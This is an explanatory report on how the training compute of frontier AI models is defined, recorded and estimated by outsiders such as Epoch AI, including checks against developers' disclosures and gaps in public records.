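# Completeness and consistency of records of frontier AI training compute

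## What training compute is and who records it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them, computers run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next example. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so counting those operations is a natural way to measure the effort that went into a model.

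Forecasters extrapolate from that count because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Lawmakers use it to decide which models a rule covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives three reasons for the legal use. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with the cost of training, so duties fall on the companies with the most money. The study regards training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but the best one available before a model is in use. The *Issue Brief* on the subject from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, treats it as a stopgap until more direct measures of capability mature. Forecasting and regulation both need a record of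 who trained which models and with how much compute, and no single such record exists.

### Operations, chips and runs

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP count measures the total work done, while the similar-looking FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed.

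Counting FLOP requires conventions. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction. *Estimation*, a documentation page from Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the largest public database of AI models, counts this as two FLOP, as chip makers do when they state speeds. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that some measuring software counts it as one, which gives a figure about half as large. An operation on low-precision numbers counts the same as one on high-precision numbers, although chips do it faster. Some papers use the petaFLOP-day, the work done in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^20 FLOP.

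A chip's advertised speed is its peak speed. For Nvidia's H800, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Chips run well below their peak in real training because they wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI puts the typical value for large runs at 30 to 50%. At 40%, one H800 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take a single H800 some 40,000 years. Developers therefore spread a run over many thousands of chips and measure it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) working for one hour.

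Utilisation has two definitions, and Epoch AI keeps a separate field for each. One covers only the operations that advance training. The other covers everything the chips execute, including results they calculate a second time because storing them would take too much memory. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving this recomputation out of training compute. Two engineers could therefore report different totals for the same run, depending on whether they include it.

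A training run is one execution of the training process with its settings fixed beforehand. Most released models come from several runs in sequence. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, teaches the model to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is all later training of the same model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes the full sequence for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining, the institute trained the model further on selected data, extended it to long documents, and fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning. The family then split into Instruct, which follows instructions, and Think, which reasons at length before it answers. Both went through preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model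 attempts tasks and is rewarded for correct answers.

According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so counting pretraining alone captured nearly all of it. Post-training has since taken a larger share. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

### Three quantities that share a name

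People say "training compute" for at least three different things.

The *final training run* is the run or runs that produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. *Cumulative training compute* is the total compute used in every stage that contributed to a model, including the training of any base model it was built on. *Development compute* is all the compute a developer uses for research and development, which covers final runs, experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases.

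For a model trained from scratch, the compute of the final training run equals the cumulative compute. The two figures differ when a developer starts from an existing model. Epoch AI estimated that the final training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute of their presumed base models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Including the base model's compute would bring the cumulative figure to between 101% and 130%, which at the low end is about 100 times the figure for the final training alone.

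Adding the cumulative figures of models that share a base counts the base more than once. For the larger size of Olmo 3, the shared base took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, the later stages of Think took 96,561, and those of Instruct took 7,128. The cumulative figure is therefore about 1.22 million GPU-hours for Think and 1.13 million for Instruct. Both are correct, but their sum, 2.35 million, is nearly twice what the institute used for the pair. When Denain and Wu total the figures for a whole company's models, they count a shared base once.

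Development compute is larger again, often by a wide margin. The final runs of the whole Olmo 3 family took 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 18%. (Morrison and colleagues use "development" more narrowly, for only the other 82%.) In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and found that training the final models took less than 4% of the total. Debugging and failed runs alone took almost 14%. Among commercial developers, Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of spending on research and development compute for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese. The final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy.

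Development compute probably can't be estimated by multiplying the compute of the final run by a constant. In the Moshi project, the ratio of development compute to final-run compute was about 6.5 for the fairly standard language model and about 40 for the novel speech model built on top of it.

It is also debatable what the cumulative figure should include. Erben and colleagues would include computation that changes the final model's parameters, and computation that makes training material specific to the model's current state. Their test case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing one move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so a count without the self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation. They would exclude failed experiments, discarded branches and the production of synthetic data that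 other models could reuse. Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because they are not comparable with hours on the main cluster.

### Four kinds of record

| Record | Who can see it | Unit of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | The developer and anyone it admits | A run, or a smaller job |
| Public statements | Everyone | Usually a model or family of models, sometimes the company |
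| Outside databases | Everyone, if the keeper publishes them | A model, in the best-known case |
| Filings with regulators or investors | The regulator or the investors, and everyone where the law or the filer allows it or once the company offers its shares to the public | Usually a model for regulators, a company and a period for investors |

Internal logs are the most direct record of training compute. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues unusually generous access to its records of Moshi, sharing logs of 3,534 runs for the most innovative parts, which it had developed over nine months, but only totals for the language model inside Moshi. About 13% of the logged runs used nearly 89% of their compute, so a log missing most of the small runs could still account for most of the compute. Companies that also serve customers need to log more details. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean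 and Larsen, 2026) sketches a log in which each line gives the GPU-hours, chip type, user, model, data and type of workload, such as research or answering customers' requests.

Public statements consist of what developers choose to disclose in technical reports and blog posts. Meta published the GPU-hours for Llama 2, including 1,720,320 for the 70-billion-parameter version, from which Epoch AI derived about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Some statements cover a whole company rather than a particular model. Epoch AI notes, for example, that OpenAI disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centres. Most developers do not break down their figures by training phase. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that when developers do publish a figure, it is usually for the final run. The report on Gopher, a DeepMind language model, expressly excluded the compute used for development and lost to interruptions.

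Outside databases gather these statements and fill some of the gaps with estimates. The main one is Epoch AI's, which has one row per model, goes back to 1950 and is open for anyone to download. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), it is updated daily. Its compute field is cumulative and includes the base model, but its training-time field excludes time spent on a previously published base model. Dividing compute by time would therefore overstate the cluster's speed for any fine-tuned model. Epoch AI also keeps datasets on chip clusters, data centres and companies, among other things. One of these records each developer's computing power at a given date in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

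Filings carry legal weight, which most of the other records lack. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a compute threshold. Investor filings cover spending. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu use figures of $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over four quarters. The two figures differ in scope, since Z.ai's covers fees to outside compute providers but omits the cost of equipment Z.ai owns. The corresponding source for OpenAI is weaker. It consists of documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw, and Epoch AI cautions that they give projections, not results, for the last quarter of that year.

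Checking one record against another requires assumptions because the units differ. A prospectus gives dollars per company per year, while a database gives FLOP per model. To link the two, Denain and Wu had to assume a price per GPU-hour, a utilisation rate and a one-quarter delay between spending on a model and releasing it.

### Completeness and consistency over time

A record is complete if every run within its stated scope has an entry and every entry has a compute figure. It is consistent over time if the figures for different years rest on the same definitions and methods, so that a change in the figures reflects a change in the world. A record can have either property without the other, as four invented models make plain (figures in units of 10^24 FLOP):

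| Model | Year | Pretraining | Post-training | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Birch | 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 | no row |
| Cedar | 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Elm | 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 | blank |

The developers did the same work in both years. Record A is complete, with a figure for all four models, but its total rises from 50 to 75 because its keeper counted only pretraining in year 1 and both stages in year 2. Record B uses one definition throughout and correctly shows no change from Alder to Cedar, but it omits each year's larger model, and so leaves out 120 of the 150 units of compute.

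The words "stated scope" matter in the first definition because some omissions are deliberate. When a model family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives preference to the version that used the most compute, so a missing smaller version is not necessarily a gap. Consistency depends on documenting changes to the database. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates a redefinition of the database's confidence labels to June 2024 and a new formula for power draw to May 2025. Anyone comparing downloads from before and after these changes needs to know about both.

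Birch and Elm illustrate two different faults. Elm has an entry with a missing value, and missing values are easy to count. In late November 2026, Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models it listed, or 38%. This percentage doesn't measure the share of the world's training compute on record, because it counts every model equally. The list includes many small and old models, and one very large run with a missing value can use more compute than hundreds of models with recorded values combined.

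Birch is a missing entry, and the number of missing entries can't be determined from the record itself. Some are only late, since Epoch AI aims to add prominent models within days but can take months to add lesser ones. Others may never be added, because a model needs reliable documentation of its existence to be included. A run that a developer keeps entirely to itself doesn't affect the fill rate. Epoch AI calls its list non-exhaustive, and its interactive charts plot only models for which it has estimates, so neither Birch nor Elm would appear on them. The full downloadable table would have a row for Elm with an empty cell, but no row for Birch.

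## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

A database keeper who needs a model's training compute first looks for a figure from the developer. If there is none, someone has to estimate it from what the developer did publish, such as the size of the model, the amount of data, the number of chips or the cost of training. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and data. If it lacks those details, it multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast. For models whose developers have published almost nothing, it infers compute from test scores.

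### Counting operations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through many layers of parameters. In a dense transformer every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one contributes a multiplication and an addition, so a single pass through the model, the forward pass, takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training must then work backwards from the error to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is six:

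training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data more than once, each pass adds its tokens again.

The rule of six is an approximation, and Epoch AI's worked example of the original 2017 transformer shows how far off it can be for a small model. The transformer had 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass and about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for the whole of training. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, over a third more. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into numbers, which the computer looks up without doing any arithmetic. Such tables are a tiny share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the error they cause nearly disappears.

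For large models, the rule of six instead underestimates compute because it leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in the same text. The computation needed for attention grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per training sequence. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the rule gives 1.99 × 10^16, so Nvidia's fuller count is 9% higher.

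Estimates can be off by much more for a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks that sends each token through only a few of them. The correct input to the formula is the number of active parameters, those that a given token passes through. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times too much.

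Estimating compute from parameter and token counts works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts before it is trained on them. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two FLOP per parameter, while training on a token takes six. To include this stage, an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many it was then trained on. A calculation that uses only the pretraining tokens omits post-training.

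### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates it with ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. Its developer, OpenAI, wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, a V100 being an older Nvidia chip. That figure already combines chips and time. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. With utilisation at 30%, the sum is

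2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI supplied the chip-days and the type of chip, but the institute had to assume the other two inputs, guessing the utilisation and inferring the number format from the company's large size and the training year, 2020. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 operations. A wrong guess about the format can matter more, because a chip's peak speed depends on it. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits, so its compute is uncertain by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts operations when it can to avoid this uncertainty.

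Sometimes outsiders have only the cost of training to work from. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by the hourly price at Scaleway, a company that rents out chips, to get chip-hours. It then converted those to an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Less direct evidence requires more assumptions, in this case that the developer paid roughly the list price.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

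Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few very large models for which outsiders can use both methods. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by its 405 billion parameters and by the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, reports the same figure for the training budget. This is only weak confirmation of the estimate, because Meta may well have used the same formula.

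The GPU-hours are a better check because they come from running the machines, not from a formula. Meta's model card, the fact sheet it released with the model, lists 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format Meta used. At that speed, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by this total gives a utilisation of 35%.

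The implied utilisation is plausible because it lies within the usual range of 30 to 50%, though it is a little under the 38 to 43% that Meta reported for the run. Much of the shortfall comes from leaving out attention. Using Nvidia's fuller count per sequence raises the total to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the implied utilisation to 38%. Restarts after hardware failures could explain the rest, as could post-training, if the model card's hours include it.

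No run can exceed 100% utilisation, so a claim that Meta trained this model in 10 million H100-hours, which implies 107%, would have to be wrong somewhere. A very low result is harder to interpret. Utilisation of 10% might mean bad engineering, a lot of training that the developer didn't mention, or a mistake in the calculation. Two mistakes are easy to make here. The model card also gives 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 together, and using that total lowers the result to 27%. Using the correct hours but the H100's 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, lowers it to 17%.

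Both sets of figures come from Meta, and a developer that wanted to mislead could adjust the tokens and the hours so that they agreed. The comparison does catch honest errors, as well as cases where a developer changes one number and carelessly forgets to change the other.

### Inferring compute from test scores

Outsiders have no parameter count, token count or GPU-hours for most of the leading closed models. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question. The estimate is the median of these values across all the benchmarks.

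Developers learn to get more from each operation, so a model from 2024 can match the score of one from 2022 with much less compute. A curve fitted to old models therefore overestimates the compute of new ones. To limit this error, the institute estimated the compute of the leading models of 2024 using curves fitted only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came later than the others, and the curve would probably have overstated its compute.

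Epoch AI tested this method by removing models with known compute from the data and estimating their compute from the rest. The results below are in units of 10^24 FLOP. For the last three rows, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model removed | Known compute | Estimate from benchmarks | Estimate divided by known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
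| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family removed) | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family removed) | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (family removed) | 38 | 46 | 1.2 |

Across all the models tested, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is quite good for a method that uses no information about the training itself, but not good enough to determine whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were both trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, yet the estimates for both are above that figure. The estimate for Llama 3 405B also changes from 26 to 46 depending on whether smaller models in the same family are used to fit the curve.

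Five of the seven estimates are too high. This alone doesn't establish a bias, because the sample is small and four of the estimates are for Llama 3 models. But there is reason to expect overestimates for the most skilful developers. If a company needs only a third of the usual compute to reach a given score, an estimate based on the common curve will be three times the compute it actually used.

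Researchers should not use compute estimates derived from benchmark scores to study how scores depend on compute. Suppose the curve used for estimation pairs a score of 60 with 10^25 FLOP and a score of 75 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a new model scores 75 and its developer keeps its compute secret, the estimator enters 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who later plots scores against compute will find the model exactly on the curve, which looks like confirmation but only reflects how the estimate was made. The estimate can also hide efficiency gains. If the developer actually used 10^25 FLOP, the true figure would have been good evidence that training had become four times as efficient. Epoch AI records how it obtained each figure so that researchers can exclude these estimates.

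Post-training further weakens estimates of pretraining compute based on benchmark scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training (lower is better). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The mismatch is sharper among OpenAI's models. The reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss. Loss does not measure compute directly, and post-training also uses compute, but anyone who inferred pretraining compute from the index would have ranked o3 above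 GPT-4.5, which is very probably incorrect.

Epoch AI had already decided against applying the method to reasoning models. It gave no number for o1 and o3, but argued that they were likely above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for training on that scale. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared how much people liked their output with how much people liked the output of Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute Meta had reported as slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

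When a developer publishes nothing, different methods can give very different estimates. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A commenter on the forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* instead calculated that 100,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit format or 6 × 10^26 in 8-bit, five to nine times Epoch's figure. This calculation assumes that OpenAI gave a cluster of that size to one run for the full three months, so it is closer to an estimate of the compute OpenAI could have used than of its actual use. The benchmark estimate has the weaknesses described above. Reported hours could settle a disagreement like this for Llama, but none are available for GPT-4.5.

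### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three grades, based on the 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The interval extends by a factor of about 3 either way for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" ones, and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a range of roughly 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with the top about a thousand times the bottom.

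The grade depends on how much the estimator had to assume. An estimate is graded Confident if the developer reported the figure. It is also Confident if only the utilisation is unknown, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. The estimate for MedBERT is graded Likely because the model's number format is unknown. Speculative estimates rely mostly on credible ranges for facts that nobody outside the company knows. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example, since the information about its training time and hardware comes from second-hand reports.

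Epoch AI's grades can mislead. A single grade covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, so a model with an exact compute figure and a guessed parameter count can have a poor grade. The labels also vary between Epoch AI's publications. In its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose entries run to about the middle of 2025, the grades are "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", and GPT-4 is graded "Low-precision".

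That list of 33 models shows fairly well how much outsiders know. Nine have High-precision estimates, including Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of xAI's Grok, but none of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight have no compute figure, only an argument that they must be above 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that they had crossed it.

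Errors can also pass from one entry to the next. The start-up Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. But Inflection had earlier reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model took at least as much and entered 1.0 × 10^25. That assumption is reasonable, but it is also the reason the model is on the list.

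### Estimates against Anthropic's disclosures

A later disclosure by the developer is the best test of an estimate, and there have been few. Anthropic has made two.

After Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, carried Mollick's note on 2 March 2025. The wording is imprecise because people often use "a 10^26 FLOP model" to mean a whole generation of models rather than an exact amount of compute.

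The cost only loosely constrains estimates of training compute. At $4 per H100-hour, $40 million buys 10 million hours, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 16-bit speed. At $2 per hour, $80 million buys 40 million hours, which gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. This agrees with what Anthropic told Mollick, but it is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI based its estimate on Anthropic's comments about the cost.

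Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a somewhat better test of outside estimates. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at "a few $10M's". The estimate falls in the middle of the range of compute that such a sum could buy. The two models' equal pretraining losses are also consistent with Epoch AI's nearly equal figures for them.

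A second, broader disclosure came on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He was arguing that a legal threshold at that level misses capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, attributes the same claim to Kaplan's article of that day.

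People began to overstate the claim within hours. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, took it to mean that Anthropic's *frontier* models mostly stay under 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed compute estimates on the site, replied by quoting McCandlish, whose claim was about most of the models Anthropic had released, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and the small ones count towards "most". So at least some leading models are below 10^26, but the largest may well be above it. The claim doesn't cover models that Anthropic has trained but not released, and Kaplan's charts include three of those from the second half of 2026.

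It is less clear what McCandlish counted for each model. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training. But 机器之心 describes it as the compute of a single training run, which leaves open how to count a model that Anthropic builds on another. Suppose the company pretrained a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later trained it further with 5 × 10^25. Each run would be below 10^26, but the cumulative figure, which is the one Epoch AI records, would be 1.3 × 10^26. Nesov thinks Anthropic probably does continue pretraining in this way, so the difference may matter in practice.

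| Claude model | Outside estimate, in FLOP | Bearing of Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Consistent with the stated cost |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Consistent, but derived from the stated cost |
| Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | None, as it came out in 2025 |
| Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | None, as it came out in 2025 |
| Opus 4 series, as a group | 3 × 10^26, then about 7 × 10^25 (Nesov) | First figure probably too high for the 2026 versions |

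The December statement is barely a test of Epoch AI's published figures, because Epoch AI's list stops before 2026. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also describes the data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. The entry for Opus 4 does look doubtful in hindsight. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than the Sonnet models and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and thought its training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If Anthropic could push the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26, the lower half of that range now seems the better guess for a 2025 model. Anthropic has not disclosed the figure, so this is an inference.

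McCandlish's complaint applies better to Nesov's estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series began with a pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the statement he cut this to about a quarter, which shows how loosely outside evidence constrains estimates for a closed model. He had worked out the model's size partly from Anthropic's likely profit margin on serving it to customers, since larger models cost more per answer. That calculation depends on the utilisation rate of the chips that serve customers, which he had assumed was 60 to 70%. At around 40%, serving costs more per parameter, so a smaller model fits the same margin. He therefore reduced the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also halved his guess for the number of training tokens per active parameter, from 120 to 60.

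Because he ties the data to the size of the model, the size enters the formula twice:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)²

The old values give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the new ones give 7.3 × 10^25. Cutting the assumed size by 31% halves the total, and the change in the data halves it again. Other combinations would have fit the statement equally well, such as a model of the original size trained on a quarter of the data.

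Nesov still allows that the largest Claude models may exceed 10^26. He works with 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and the word "most" does not rule that out. IT之家, reporting McCandlish's post, adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. If Anthropic is right, estimators who calibrate on other developers' models will overestimate the training compute of Claude models in particular, and their error can't be assumed to be the same size for OpenAI's or Google's models.

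## Which models and training runs are missing from the public record

Models drop out of the public record at three stages. Database maintainers may not learn that a model exists, may decide that it doesn't belong in the database, or may not find time to estimate its compute with the methods in the last section.

### How a model enters Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI finds older models through literature reviews, histories of the field, highly cited conference papers and other people's earlier datasets. Its staff find new releases by following the news, benchmark results and the main developers' announcements. A model qualifies for an entry if reliable documents show that it exists and matters to machine learning, it learns from data, and somebody actually trained it.

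Some entries also get the label "notable". Epoch AI's *Downloads* recommends this subset for data analysis, so the criteria for the label affect many published trends. A model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add others at their discretion.

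Nearly all of these criteria depend on something public. Citations require a paper, users require a product, and a state-of-the-art result requires a public score. The cost criterion concerns the training itself, but staff can apply it only once they have a cost estimate. A company could spend $500 million training a model for its own engineers without meeting any criterion that outsiders could check.

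Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes near-daily additions, and between 13 June and late November 2026 the table grew from 3,545 models to 3,731, or slightly more than one a day. Staff enter the easy facts about a model first and may add a compute estimate only after more work, so the entry and the estimate are often added at different times. Some models therefore lack a compute figure even though their developers published plenty about them, and a count of blank cells doesn't separate these from models about which outsiders know nothing.

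### How much of the table is filled

Training compute is recorded for 38% of models, which is in the middle of the range for the facts an estimator would want. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *Records* and cover all 3,731 models.

| Field | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
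| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Utilisation, counting only useful operations | 63 | 2% |

More models have a compute figure than a known chip, because compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens alone. The last row shows that the hardware method rarely works without a guess about utilisation.

The fill rate is much higher for the largest models. It is 76% on Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, presumably because Epoch works hardest on the models people ask about most. But none of the high-precision figures on that list is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the fill rate can be high even when developers disclose almost nothing.

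Epoch AI's documentation doesn't break the fill rates down by release year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses Epoch AI's data on notable models, indicates that some leading developers now disclose less. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for about three years. According to the report, this understates the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. The compute series kept rising over the same period because Epoch AI can estimate compute in other ways. The compute column has kept filling while the inputs for the better estimation methods have become scarcer, so a growing share of recent figures for leading models probably rests on indirect evidence such as benchmark scores.

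Stanford HAI warns that its comparison of American and Chinese models can't be fully substantiated for recent years, because American developers have not directly reported their models' training compute. This is a fair description of the leading closed models, but not of all American models. Meta reported the compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI has published GPU-hours for Olmo 3.

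Entries for the most recent years are also incomplete. The survey used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026 and counted 95 notable models for 2025, fewer than for 2024, with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. The web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. It doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that it used a later copy of the database, since Epoch AI keeps adding models it had missed. If so, Epoch AI added 14 models from those two countries within months, and late additions may explain some or all of the apparent decline in 2025.

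### Two audits of disclosure

A database keeper can fill a cell with an estimate, so the share of filled cells is a poor measure of what developers publish. Two audits measured developers' disclosures directly.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts. Nine indicators concern compute, including the compute used in the final training run, the compute including research and development, the hardware, and the duration of the run. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and the use and effects of models after release.

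The drop of nearly 18 points overstates how much the same companies cut back, because the index changed its list of companies. Of the four new companies, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the group averages that Wan and colleagues report imply about 30 each for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Without these four, the average of the other nine would be about 49, so the new companies account for nearly half of the drop. Some companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out, which moved the average.

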